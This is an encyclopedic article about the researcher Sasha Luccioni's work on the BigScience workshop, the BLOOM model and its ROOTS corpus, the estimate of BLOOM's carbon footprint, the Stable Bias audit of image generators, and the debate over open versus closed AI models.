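# Sasha Luccioni on open science and her part in the BigScience workshop

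## BigScience and Luccioni's part in it, 2021–2022

Sasha Luccioni is a computer scientist who studies the environmental impact of artificial intelligence (AI) and the data used to build it. From 2021 to 2026 she worked at Hugging Face, a company that runs a public website where developers share AI models and datasets. Soon after arriving she joined BigScience, an open collaboration that built the language model BLOOM and published much of its process. She has argued since then that such openness makes AI developers accountable, and this later brought her into dispute with laboratories that keep their models closed.

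According to Luccioni's *CV*, she earned a doctorate in cognitive computing at the Université du Québec à Montréal in 2018 and worked at the speech-software company Nuance and the bank Morgan Stanley. From 2019 to 2021 she was a postdoctoral researcher at the Université de Montréal and Mila, Quebec's AI institute, where she worked with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on AI-generated images of the effects of climate change.

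### Language models and kinds of openness

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and so able to write and answer. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens is then the product of these predictions:

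$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, known as parameters or weights, until its predictions fit the training text. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters.

Developers can open such a system to outsiders by degrees. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, which are the trained numbers, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service. With open weights, the developer releases these numbers so that others can run and study the model themselves, but may still not disclose where the training text came from. Open documentation is public information on how the developer made the model, including its data, code, tests, energy use and emissions. A laboratory could in principle publish all of this without releasing the weights. Open science goes further than open weights because it opens the process,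 data, code and results of the research to outsiders.

### How BigScience worked

BigScience grew out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS. GENCI and IDRIS, both French public computing bodies, had a supercomputer, Jean Zay, with close to 2,700 of the graphics processors used to train models. The three men discussed what it could do for AI research and settled on a model of around 100 billion parameters. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' own account, explains that they settled on this because developers trained most models of that size in private, with no oversight from the research community or the people the models might harm. Money kept most researchers out as well. *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024), the paper that documents the model, names EleutherAI,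 a grassroots research collective, as the only non-corporate group outside China already developing large models of this type.

BigScience opened publicly in May 2021 and held its closing workshop on 27 May 2022. Over 1,200 people registered. Akiki and colleagues could identify 365 of them who contributed directly to the released work, and the 308 contributors on their map lived in 38 countries. The smaller figures better reflect who did the work, since registering only gave people access to the communication channels.

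Ten initial proposals for working groups grew into 30 groups, on subjects as varied as tokenisation, historical texts, law and carbon emissions. Members could belong to several. They wrote in shared documents that everyone in the project could read, and the chairs met every two weeks. The groups made decisions by consensus: before moving on, a group was supposed to address the concerns of everyone who was affected by a decision or knew the subject. This was hard to fit into a fixed slot on a supercomputer. The groups should have set rules for handling data before searching for it, and searched for it before cleaning it, but they had to do much of this at the same time.

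Members also drafted an ethical charter and adopted it by questionnaire. It commits BigScience to inclusivity, diversity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility. Openness meant that AI researchers anywhere could join, and members promised to release the results openly while taking account of the risks of use. Responsibility includes the environment, so members also promised to develop tools to monitor and lower the energy use and carbon footprint of what they made. This became a large part of Luccioni's job.

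### ROOTS, BLOOM and the licence

BigScience trained BLOOM on ROOTS, a corpus of 498 datasets containing 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how the participants put it together. They chose the sources of 62 per cent of it themselves, partly in hackathons with groups such as Masakhane, which works on African languages. Any three fluent speakers could propose another language if they agreed to select its sources and guide its processing. The other 38 per cent came from OSCAR, a collection of text from a web crawl. The organisers used OSCAR because the hand-picked sources had left them about a third short of the text that their computing budget called for, and because they wanted a model comparable with others, which relied heavily on web text. Native speakers set the filters for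 each web language, and these removed 5 per cent of the Basque documents and nearly half of the Bengali ones.

Despite this care, the languages in ROOTS are unevenly represented. English makes up 30 per cent of the dataset, while the whole Niger-Congo family of African languages accounts for 0.4 gigabytes, well under a thousandth of the total.

BigScience could distribute only 223 of the 498 datasets in the corpus because of their licences, privacy risks and its agreements with the original custodians. Researchers had to apply for access to the rest. BLOOM therefore falls some way short of full open science, though because of other people's rights in the text rather than commercial secrecy.

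Training took about three and a half months on 384 of Jean Zay's processors, and the engineers published a log of what went wrong. BigScience released the model in early July 2022 with its code and a model card, a document describing its technical details, training, intended uses and limitations. The organisers wrote on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site that they wanted language communities to be able to examine the model after the workshop, regardless of location or employer.

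The code has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, but the members wrote a new licence for the weights. Under that licence (BigScience, 2022), anyone may copy, modify and redistribute the model without charge, but 13 clauses prohibit particular uses, and anyone who passes the model on must bind the next users to the same limits. The licensors also reserve a right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that breaks the terms. In an entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, the project acknowledges that openness and responsible use can conflict. It defends the restrictions on the grounds that they cover uses that were technically unsuitable for the model or raised ethical or legal concerns.

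Under the definition of open source that the Open Source Initiative has kept since the late 1990s, a licence may not restrict who uses a program or what they use it for. BLOOM's licence lets anyone have the model but limits what they do with it, so it doesn't meet this definition, however well-meant the limits are. Responsible AI Licenses' *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* reports that people kept asking after the release whether BLOOM was open at all, and that the group added "Open" to the name of the follow-up licence.

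### What Luccioni did

Luccioni co-chaired the carbon working group and took part in the groups on bias and documentation. The *BLOOM* paper lists her among 35 major contributors, a category for people without whom the model would not have happened or who gave BigScience more than a fifth of their time. Names after the first are in random order, so her eighth place does not reflect how much she contributed. She is also listed under dataset, evaluation and interpretability, and broader impacts, the last of which covers the charter, the licence, the model card and the research on privacy and carbon. She is not listed under tokenisation, architecture or engineering.

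The carbon group's work led to a separate study of BLOOM's emissions. Luccioni had started working on training text earlier, at Mila, with Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages from which developers take much of their data. For *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) drew a random 1 per cent of the files in one release, selected pages by language and analysed the remaining 5.8 million. They looked for hate speech in three ways. A neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.24 per cent of the pages, an older type of statistical classifier flagged 4.02 per cent, and a search for pages with at least three terms from a list flagged 6.38 per cent. Sexual terms appeared on 2.36 per cent of the pages.

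These percentages show how many pages each method flagged. The authors read only samples of the flagged pages, and the three methods picked out different kinds of material, from racial slurs to conspiracy theories to violent pornography, so the similar percentages are less reassuring than they look. The test of filtering is the stronger result. Developers often clean web text by training a small model on Wikipedia and scoring how well it predicts each page, on the theory that predictable pages are better written. In the best-scoring third of the sample, pages with ten or more sexual terms fell from 0.73 per cent to 0.08. But the filter barely reduced hate speech, which went from 6.38 to 6.19 per cent by the term count, while the neural network flagged a slightly higher share than before.

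Luccioni and Viviano did not train a model on the text, so they could not measure how much harm it does downstream. They did conclude more generally that "corpora transparency is a prerequisite for language model accountability". Luccioni did not have a corpus of her own until several months later.

Laurençon and colleagues credit Luccioni with co-leading, with Margaret Mitchell, the final effort to remove personal information from ROOTS, the BigScience corpus. They also credit her with helping to filter and clean the corpus and write the paper. The team used pattern-matching rules to find and redact email addresses, social media handles, internet addresses, and identifiers such as phone and credit card numbers. They applied the rules to the OSCAR web text, which they judged the riskiest part of the corpus. They used these rules as a fallback because a more ambitious tool, built by another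 group to recognise names in over 100 languages, could not process so much text before the computing slot began. Nobody had fully worked out how that tool would affect the model, either. The simpler rules left names and street addresses in place.

Outsiders can check some of this themselves. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), which Luccioni wrote with seven co-authors, presents a search engine for the entire corpus, including the datasets that BigScience cannot distribute. One mode ranks passages by how well they match a query, and the other finds exact strings. Both show only short snippets, up to 128 words in the ranked mode, so that users can inspect the text without being able to rebuild it. An improved version of the redaction rules hides personal details in the results.

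Using the search tool, a researcher found that BLOOM should not be tested on XNLI, a common test of language understanding, because the training data made its score unreliable as a sign of general ability. In another test, four of BLOOM's ten completions of the words "Two Muslims walked into" involved guns or death. A search for "Two Muslims" returned many passages about violence or terrorism in the OSCAR web text, and more varied ones in Wikipedia and academic papers. Ten completions is a very small sample, and a search cannot prove that those passages caused the bias. But it suggests where researchers could look for the cause, and nobody outside a closed laboratory can run the same search on that laboratory's training text.

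Users can flag a result that seems to infringe someone's privacy or copyright, and Piktus and colleagues suggest that any later project on the same data could use the flags to honour removal requests. But the body BigScience had set up to govern the data lasted only as long as the workshop, so afterwards there was no standing authority to deal with a report from someone who found their own writing in ROOTS.

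### Weaknesses, and what became of BLOOM

BigScience never became a legal entity. Akiki and colleagues explain that founding one would have taken too long, and that an informal project was easier for many people to join without going through their employers. But without a legal entity, the project could not pay contributors or cover costs such as licensing fees, and some companies' lawyers made joining harder. The lack of an entity also weakens the licence, which names "the participants of BigScience" as licensor, because it is hard to see who among more than a thousand volunteers would take a violator to court.

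Hugging Face often put in its own staff and resources when the search for consensus threatened a deadline. Two of its employees managed the programme, one of them full-time, and most discussion took place on its internal chat system. The organisers say it is "far from certain" that the project would have achieved what it did without this support. Luccioni also worked for the company, and she lists BigScience as part of her job there. So the project is good evidence that a company, a state computing centre and several hundred volunteers can build a large model in the open, but not that volunteers could do it by themselves.

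Only 24 people, about 2 per cent of those who registered, answered the closing survey, so it is limited evidence of how the volunteers felt. They rated the project highly, and almost 70 per cent would have joined a successor, but they complained about poor communication between groups, the dominance of English and the difficulty of getting oriented after starting late. People who drifted away were probably the least likely to answer, and the organisers could trace no contribution from more than two thirds of those who signed up.

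Newer open-weight models have long since overtaken BLOOM as a working tool. One reason may be that it was trained on relatively little text for its size, 366 billion tokens, or roughly two per parameter. During training, other researchers published revised estimates of how much text a model needs for its size, and the team responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated text. Laurençon and colleagues mention models of the same period trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly four times BLOOM's total.

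BLOOM has held up better on openness. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, written after BLOOM's release, requires developers to share code, data and parameters under legal terms that the organisation approves. For the data, developers may instead provide information detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, as the newsletter Interconnects explains in *On the current definition of open-source AI*. The organisation's first list of systems that passed consisted of Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. BLOOM would also have passed if it had a different licence.

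## Counting the carbon footprint of BLOOM, 2022–2023

BigScience's charter committed its members to monitoring the energy use of what they built. Luccioni did this for BLOOM with Sylvain Viguier of the chip company Graphcore and Anne-Laure Ligozat of the French laboratory LISN. Their 2023 paper, *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, estimates that training the final model emitted 50.5 tonnes of CO2eq. About half came from the electricity that ran the computation, the only part most earlier estimates had counted.

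CO2eq, or carbon dioxide equivalent, is a single unit for the warming effect of different greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of methane warms the climate about 25 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide, so it counts as 25 tonnes of CO2eq.

### Earlier estimates and calculators

The best-known early estimate came from Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*. They ran several language models for up to a day each, sampled the processors' power draw, and multiplied the average by the developers' published training times. They multiplied the result by 1.58 to account for power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity use divided by the part that reaches its computers. Finally, they multiplied by the carbon intensity of the average American grid, the CO2eq emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity.

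This method put the emissions from training one ordinary translation model at 192 pounds of CO2eq, about a tenth of a passenger's share of a flight between New York and San Francisco. It put Google's automated search for a better design of that model at 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), about five times the lifetime emissions of a car. EleutherAI's researchers noted in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) that the press often quoted this larger figure as typical of large language models. In response, they tracked their own emissions and calculated 31.7 tonnes for developing and training a model with 20 billion parameters.

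The figure for Google's search was also far too high. Google had used its own chips, whose power draw was not public, so Strubell and colleagues based their estimate on ordinary graphics processors in an average data centre. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at Google, cut the estimate 88-fold by working from the actual search, chips and data centre, which outsiders could not have done.

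Luccioni had meanwhile helped build the Machine Learning Emissions Calculator, which Lacoste, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) presented in *Quantifying the Carbon Emissions of Machine Learning*. A user enters the processor type, training hours and server location, and gets an estimate of emissions. Location matters a great deal because, in the calculator's data, emissions from North American servers range from 20 grams of CO2eq per kilowatt-hour in Quebec to 737 in Iowa. Cloud companies rarely disclosed where their electricity came from, so the calculator is based on the assumption that every data centre draws on its local grid.

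CodeCarbon, a later tool that Luccioni also helped write, tracks a program's energy use as it runs. It has been downloaded over 300,000 times, according to Innovators Under 35's *Sasha Luccioni* (2023), an award page from *MIT Technology Review*. Even so, few research papers reported results from such tools, and the tools' estimates differed considerably.

### The final training run

Luccioni and her co-authors followed the life cycle assessment approach, which covers a product from the extraction of raw materials to disposal. They lacked data on those two stages, so they covered only the stages from the manufacture of the computers to the model's use. They described this as the first attempt to estimate the broader carbon footprint of a large language model, although Lakim, Almazrouei and colleagues had already proposed something similar for an Arabic model in their 2022 paper, *A Holistic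 Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor*.

The largest part is dynamic consumption, the power drawn by running the computation. BigScience used 1,082,990 GPU hours, where one GPU hour is one graphics processor working for an hour. Nvidia, which makes the processors, rates each at 400 watts, and the French grid emitted about 57 grams of CO2eq per kilowatt-hour:

$$1{,}082{,}990\ \text{h}\times 0.4\ \text{kW}=433{,}196\ \text{kWh}$$

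$$433{,}196\ \text{kWh}\times 0.057\ \text{kg/kWh}\approx 24{,}700\ \text{kg}$$

The processors' rated power is an upper bound on the power they actually draw. Luccioni and her co-authors used it because they could not record the actual draw throughout training, and they justified the choice by noting that the processors were busy almost all the time.

Idle consumption is the power that machines draw when they are switched on but not computing. Luccioni and her co-authors measured the relevant part of Jean Zay in three states. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Leaving the servers on but idle added 64 kilowatts, and training BLOOM added another 109, for a total of 200. Scaled up to the whole run, the idle share came to 256,646 kilowatt-hours, or 14.6 tonnes.

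That figure matches the 64 kilowatts alone and omits the 27 kilowatts of infrastructure, although the paper discusses them as part of the overhead. Scaled the same way, the infrastructure would add about 107,000 kilowatt-hours and 6 tonnes.

A larger error in the other direction probably made the study's estimate too high. The 384 processors would draw 154 kilowatts at their rated power, but training raised the cluster's measured draw by only 109 kilowatts. If the cluster drew 200 kilowatts for all 118 days of training, it used about 568,000 kilowatt-hours and emitted 32 tonnes. The study gives 39 tonnes for dynamic and idle consumption, even without the infrastructure. Its power readings therefore suggest a total nearer 44 tonnes than 50.

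The remaining part of the total is embodied emissions, which come from making the hardware. Luccioni and her co-authors spread these over the hours the hardware is used, assuming 2,500 kilograms of CO2eq for each server and 150 for each graphics processor. IDRIS, the centre that runs Jean Zay, replaces its machines after about six years and keeps them busy 85 per cent of the time, so each works for roughly 44,700 hours. That works out to 56 grams an hour for a server and a little over 3 for a processor. With eight processors to a server, BLOOM's share was 7.6 tonnes for the servers and 3.6 for the processors, or 11.2 in all.

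The *BLOOM* paper, which Luccioni co-authored, gives a much higher figure for training, about 81 tonnes. Both papers list the parts of the footprint separately. Their figures for manufacture and dynamic consumption are the same, but the *BLOOM* paper gives 45 tonnes for idle consumption instead of 14.6.

### Trial runs

BigScience trained many smaller models before the final one, and the carbon study includes them. All the project's computing took 3.46 million GPU hours and emitted 66.3 tonnes through dynamic consumption. The final model accounts for 37 per cent of these emissions. A trial model with 104 billion parameters accounts for 15.2 tonnes, a series of models with around 1 billion parameters for 9.1 tonnes, and testing the models for 2.5 tonnes.

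Some of these runs were useful. The engineers ran into numerical instability in the 104-billion-parameter model and solved it for BLOOM by changing the number format, and BigScience released several of the smaller models. But a developer who reports only the final run leaves out most of the emissions. Meta's researchers had estimated that experiments roughly doubled the footprint of their model OPT, while BigScience's experiments multiplied its footprint by 2.7.

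Luccioni and colleagues estimate that the whole project emitted about 124 tonnes, including idle and embodied emissions. This total appears to be a mistake, because it adds the project's 73.3 tonnes of idle and embodied emissions to the final model's 50.5 tonnes, which already include that model's share. Adding the 73.3 tonnes to the project's 66.3 tonnes of dynamic emissions gives about 140 tonnes.

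### BLOOM in service

The 50.5 tonnes do not include inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. To measure the energy this takes, Luccioni and her co-authors used CodeCarbon to track a copy of BLOOM on Google's cloud for about 18 days. It ran on 16 graphics processors and answered 230,768 requests, or 558 an hour. It used 914 kilowatt-hours, about 4 watt-hours per request. People later used this per-request figure to estimate the energy use of closed models.

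Most of this energy went to keeping the model in memory. In ten-minute periods with almost no requests, the system still used about 0.28 kilowatt-hours, roughly three quarters of its average consumption, or 3 of the 4 watt-hours per request. The energy per request therefore depends heavily on traffic. With ten times as many requests on the same machines, assuming they could handle them, the fixed part would fall from 3 watt-hours per request to 0.3.

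The system also answered each request as it arrived, whereas a busy service can make better use of its processors by handling several requests together, which is called batching. BLOOM's processors drew only 78 to 171 watts each, well below their 400-watt rating. The authors presented this as one of many possible set-ups, and it is a poor guide to how much energy a heavily used commercial service would need.

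The Google servers were in a region where the grid emitted 394 grams of CO2eq per kilowatt-hour, so the service emitted about 19 kilograms a day. At that rate, this one copy would take about three and a half years to emit as much as the training computation did (24.7 tonnes).

### Comparison with GPT-3, Gopher and OPT

The study also compares BLOOM with three models of similar or larger size: OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Meta's OPT. The emissions below cover dynamic consumption only. Luccioni and her co-authors had to infer some of the other developers' numbers from incomplete reports. The last column shows what each model's emissions would be at the grid carbon intensity used for GPT-3.

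| Model | Parameters (billion) | Energy (MWh) | Grid (g CO2eq/kWh) | Emissions (tonnes) | Emissions at 429 g/kWh (tonnes) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 1,287 | 429 | 502 | 502 |
| Gopher | 280 | 1,066 | 330 | 352 | 458 |
| OPT | 175 | 324 | 231 | 70 | 130 |
| BLOOM | 176 | 433 | 57 | 25 | 186 |

GPT-3's emissions figure of 502 tonnes excludes data-centre overhead. Its energy figure includes that overhead, so multiplying energy by carbon intensity gives 552 tonnes.

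GPT-3's training emitted about 20 times as much as BLOOM's. The difference in grids accounts for a factor of 7.5, and the difference in energy use for a factor of 2.7. GPT-3 ran on older, less efficient processors, which explains some of the difference in energy use. Patterson and colleagues show that the 429 grams are an average for the United States, so the true emissions depend on the power sources that supplied OpenAI's data centre.

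BLOOM's low emissions were due mostly to French nuclear power and very little to openness. A closed laboratory training the same model on Jean Zay would have had the same advantage. BLOOM took a third more energy than OPT and would have emitted more on the same grid. Meta's researchers made a similar comparison in *LLaMA* (2023), recalculating the emissions of OPT and BLOOM as if both had been trained in one data centre.

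Open weights may also reduce emissions by sparing others from training their own models. The Meta researchers hoped that releasing LLaMA would have this effect. Luccioni similarly told MIT Technology Review, in *We're getting a better idea of AI's true carbon footprint* (2022), that the BLOOM study might encourage researchers to adapt existing models instead of building bigger ones. Nobody measured how much training either release prevented.

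### Access and missing data

Luccioni and her co-authors could measure idle consumption because IDRIS let them experiment on its cluster. IDRIS also told them how long it kept its machines and how heavily it used them. They took the GPU hours for the final model and the trial runs from BigScience's records of its computing jobs. Someone with only BLOOM's weights could measure the energy needed to run the model, but not the energy used in abandoned experiments. This part of the study therefore depended more on open documentation and a cooperative computing centre than on open weights.

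A closed laboratory could supply the same information, but outsiders would have only the numbers that the company selects. The GPT-3 estimate uses OpenAI's own power measurements, and Google's researchers published figures for several of the company's models. The BLOOM authors published their data and code, and their separate figures for hours, power and carbon intensity let readers redo the calculation with different assumptions. They urged other developers to break down their totals in this way and to report the emissions from research and testing too.

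BigScience was an open project, but it could not compel its suppliers to disclose data. Nvidia did not publish the footprint of its processors, so the 150-kilogram figure came from an outside estimate of the minimum. The server figure was for a similar machine from the same manufacturer, HPE. Luccioni and her co-authors had less access on Google's cloud than on Jean Zay, so they inferred the split between idle and dynamic consumption from quiet periods instead of measuring it directly. They left out the manufacture of the network and cooling equipment because they had no adequate data on it.

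A later study of the same supercomputer helps to check some of these guesses. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, call the BLOOM study the most complete earlier work of its kind. Lavallée, of IDRIS, had taken part in the talks that led to BigScience. By 2026, Nvidia had published a figure of 164 kilograms for the H100, a newer processor, though it covers only part of manufacturing. The guess of 150 kilograms for BLOOM's processors was therefore reasonable.

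Leaving out the other equipment probably mattered more. In the part of Jean Zay that trained Lucie, servers and processors accounted for only about a third of manufacturing emissions, and storage, power and cooling equipment for the rest, so BLOOM's figure of 11.2 tonnes for embodied emissions is probably too low. Léobet and colleagues also had metered electricity for the whole partition, which avoids the problem with rated power. But they did not count Lucie's failed and exploratory runs, so the BLOOM study is more complete in that respect.

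### Reception and the model card

Strubell, whose own estimate had started much of the debate, told MIT Technology Review that the study was "the most thorough, honest, and knowledgeable analysis" of a large model's footprint that she knew of. David Rolnick of McGill University called the findings a wake-up call for people who use such models, often large technology companies. Rolnick was not an author, but he is thanked in the paper for his help.

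MIT Technology Review wrongly reported that the 50 tonnes included the energy for running BLOOM after training, and the award page for Luccioni repeated the error the following year. Nature's *Generative AI's environmental costs are soaring* (2024) cites BLOOM as evidence that developers can build a model of GPT-3's size with a much lower carbon footprint. This is true, but it mainly supports choosing a cleaner grid. CIFAR's *Generative AI doesn't have to generate climate disaster* (2023) describes a policy report in which Luccioni used BLOOM as the case study.

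BLOOM's model card at first mentioned nuclear power and the reuse of waste heat but listed emissions and electricity use as "forthcoming". A user named Charlolegossbo accused the project of greenwashing in a post on the model's discussion page, *Why are the training carbon emissions still not available*. The user objected that the card's "Environmental Impact" section omitted the harm done by uranium mining, and said BigScience should have estimated the impact before training. A member of the project replied that the team was still gathering data. The finished study addressed only part of the complaint. It covers greenhouse gases but not water use or the local damage from mining.

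After the preprint came out, *Add carbon emissions metadata*, a change by TimeRobber and julien-c, added an emissions figure to the card's machine-readable header. The figure, 24,700,000 grams, covers only dynamic emissions and is about half of the study's total. In the discussion of the change, julien-c noted that the "Environmental Impact" section still needed filling in and suggested leaving it to Luccioni. A copy of the card in the documentation of PaddleNLP, a software library for language models, still has "forthcoming" in both places.

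## Open models against closed laboratories, from 2023

BLOOM came with public records of its data, code and emissions. When OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in March 2023, it disclosed much less. The 98-page technical report left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* described it as the company's most secretive release so far. Luccioni was one of many researchers who objected, and by April she was arguing more generally that outsiders cannot hold developers to account for systems they cannot examine.

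### GPT-4 and the pause letter

Luccioni told Vice that, as a scientist, she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. It also bothered her that OpenAI disclosed neither the hours human annotators worked nor the emissions from training. In Nature's *GPT-4 is here* (2023), she called closed models "dead-ends in science", because only OpenAI could keep building on its research. The company did accept in principle that outsiders should check its work. *Calling it shut on OpenAI* (Schmidt, 2023) quotes its commitment to independent auditing, which comes straight after its refusal to give details.

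Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that more than 30,000 people eventually signed. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and use the time to write safety protocols that independent experts would audit. In Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, Luccioni called the letter "essentially misdirection". She thought it drew attention to hypothetical harms and away from present ones, which lawmakers could address by requiring transparency about training data or limiting where companies may use the models.

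She developed this reply in an article for WIRED in April 2023. She argued that people discover the harms of an AI system by examining it, and that they cannot repeat an examination if the developer can change the system at will. She therefore wanted developers to disclose their data, code and safety features. Luccioni did not think disclosure was enough by itself, and a company can document a flaw without fixing it. She also wanted audits by people independent of the developer, with consequences for companies that fail them.

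This argument doesn't strictly require open weights, since a closed laboratory could publish its documentation, keep old versions of a model available and admit auditors. Luccioni was also closer to the letter's supporters than the exchange suggests, because both sides wanted outside audits. Yoshua Bengio, who had worked with her at Mila, signed the letter. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he worried that competition would push companies to abandon "good habits of transparency and open science", and called for more oversight. He thought it important to study both near-term and long-term risks, while Luccioni thought that attention to the long-term risks came at the expense of the near-term ones.

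### *Stable Bias*

Luccioni had just tried an external audit herself. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) compared three systems that make pictures from written prompts: versions 1.4 and 2 of Stable Diffusion, which have open weights, and OpenAI's DALL·E 2, which is closed. Luccioni and her colleagues designed the method to use only the pictures, so that it would work on systems whose insides they could not see.

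They asked each system for a "photo portrait" of people in 150 occupations, with and without one of 20 adjectives, and collected ten pictures for each prompt. They also asked for pictures of people at work, using 68 combinations of gender and ethnicity terms. Together, the two sets of prompts produced 96,540 pictures. The final version of the paper covers 146 of the occupations.

The team avoided labelling individuals, because deciding by eye whether an invented person is, say, a Black woman would have been arbitrary. Instead, they used a neural network to convert the pictures whose prompts stated an identity into lists of numbers, and used those numbers to sort the pictures into 24 groups by similarity. They then checked which group each occupation picture most resembled. For 40 per cent of the occupation pictures, it was a single group that consisted largely of pictures from prompts for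 white men or for people of unspecified gender.

The table divides the occupations into fifths by the share of women in the American workforce. The last three columns give the percentage of each system's pictures that fell into groups associated with the word "woman".

| Occupations | Women in US workforce (%) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 (%) | Stable Diffusion 2 (%) | DALL·E 2 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
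| Fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle fifth | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Pictures from all three systems followed the real pattern of employment but mostly showed too few women, and DALL·E 2 was by far the worst. It also did badly on ethnicity. In the occupations with the most Black workers, where they make up 22 per cent of the workforce, about 16 per cent of Stable Diffusion's pictures fell into groups associated with Black people, compared with 4.5 per cent of DALL·E 2's. The DALL·E 2 figure hardly changed between sets of occupations.

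Each group mixes pictures from several kinds of prompt, so these percentages are not counts of women or of Black people. The team checked the results on gender by having a second program write captions. Of the captions that mentioned gender, 20 per cent referred to women for DALL·E 2, compared with 38 and 33 per cent for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. Captioning programs also have biases, but both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

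So outsiders could find a serious bias in a closed system without its weights, data or code, which makes the first step of Luccioni's argument weaker than it sounds. The audit had trouble at the second step, because Luccioni and colleagues could reach DALL·E 2 only through OpenAI's service. They could not tell whether OpenAI was rewriting their prompts, filtering the results or changing the model from one day to the next. In July 2022, OpenAI had announced that it had added a technique to make the pictures more diverse, and many people guessed that it worked by adding words to prompts. If the technique was running during the audit, DALL·E 2 came last despite it.

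OpenAI had reported that removing explicit images from the training data made DALL·E 2 more biased. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #4* (2023) adds the company's guess that the data tended to show women in sexualised contexts, so the filter may have removed many images of women. Only someone with the training data could have found this, because the cause could not be seen in the pictures the model generated. Luccioni, by contrast, had been able to test filters on web text at Mila because Common Crawl is public.

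Open weights also allowed the team to run the same test on 11 other popular systems, which developers had built by retraining Stable Diffusion. The diversity of their output varied a good deal despite their common origin, so retraining can evidently change a model's bias. Nobody outside OpenAI could have made such a comparison with variants of DALL·E 2.

### Research on closed models

Other researchers took up the problem of repeatability. *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines* (Rogers, 2023), which credits Luccioni among those who helped with it, argues that scientists cannot meaningfully study closed models, so reviewers should not expect every new paper to compare its results with GPT-4's. This had some effect, since ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main conferences on language technology, now tells reviewers not to ask for such comparisons.

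*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail how closed models hinder research. Developers update closed models, sometimes without notice, and later withdraw them. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 comparison because both versions have been withdrawn. Closed products also add hidden instructions, filters and search tools to the language model, so a researcher cannot tell which part produced an answer. Finally, chat services show only text. A researcher measuring a model's confidence in a medical diagnosis needs the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, and asking the model to state them in words is no substitute.

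The paper accepts closed models for some purposes. A single run of a closed model is enough to prove that some system can do a task, and closed models can also supply candidate solutions that researchers check for themselves. A provider could solve the problem of changing versions by keeping dated versions available, although Michaelov and colleagues know of none that gives the necessary assurances. Open weights let a researcher look inside a model, but explaining its behavior may also require the training data or code.

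Many scientists rely on open weights. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles collected more than 250 publications whose methods required them. This shows that open weights are useful to science, but not that they make developers accountable, since a biologist can adapt an open model to a new task without holding anyone to account.

### The case for keeping weights closed

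Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the secrecy over GPT-4 on both grounds given in the report, competition and safety. He said that the model had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build, and that many competitors wanted to do the same. On safety, he said that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its work openly in its early years, and that within a few years everyone would see that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise".

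The safety argument against releasing weights is strong. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can change the model or shut it down, but it cannot recall weights that people have already copied. Anyone with the weights can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. BLOOM's licence reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the licensors had no practical way to do so on somebody else's computer.

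The safety argument for secrecy is weaker for documentation. A list of data sources or a figure for emissions gives a would-be attacker very little. Details of the architecture and training method are a harder case, because they might help a careless competitor catch up. But safety and commercial advantage are both reasons to keep those details secret, and an outsider cannot tell which is the motive. Schmidt suspected a further motive, that hiding the training data made it harder for copyright holders to sue.

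In 2023, Luccioni's own team acknowledged the risk in "Ethical Openness", Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, which says that openness "faces the tension of less risk control" and rejects an all-or-nothing view of releases. Luccioni is the last of nine authors, listed in order of contribution, so the newsletter is better evidence of the team's position than of hers. It describes a system for users to flag harmful models. Hugging Face can then make a model less visible, ask its owner to control who downloads it, or disable access. These measures slow a model's spread but don't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

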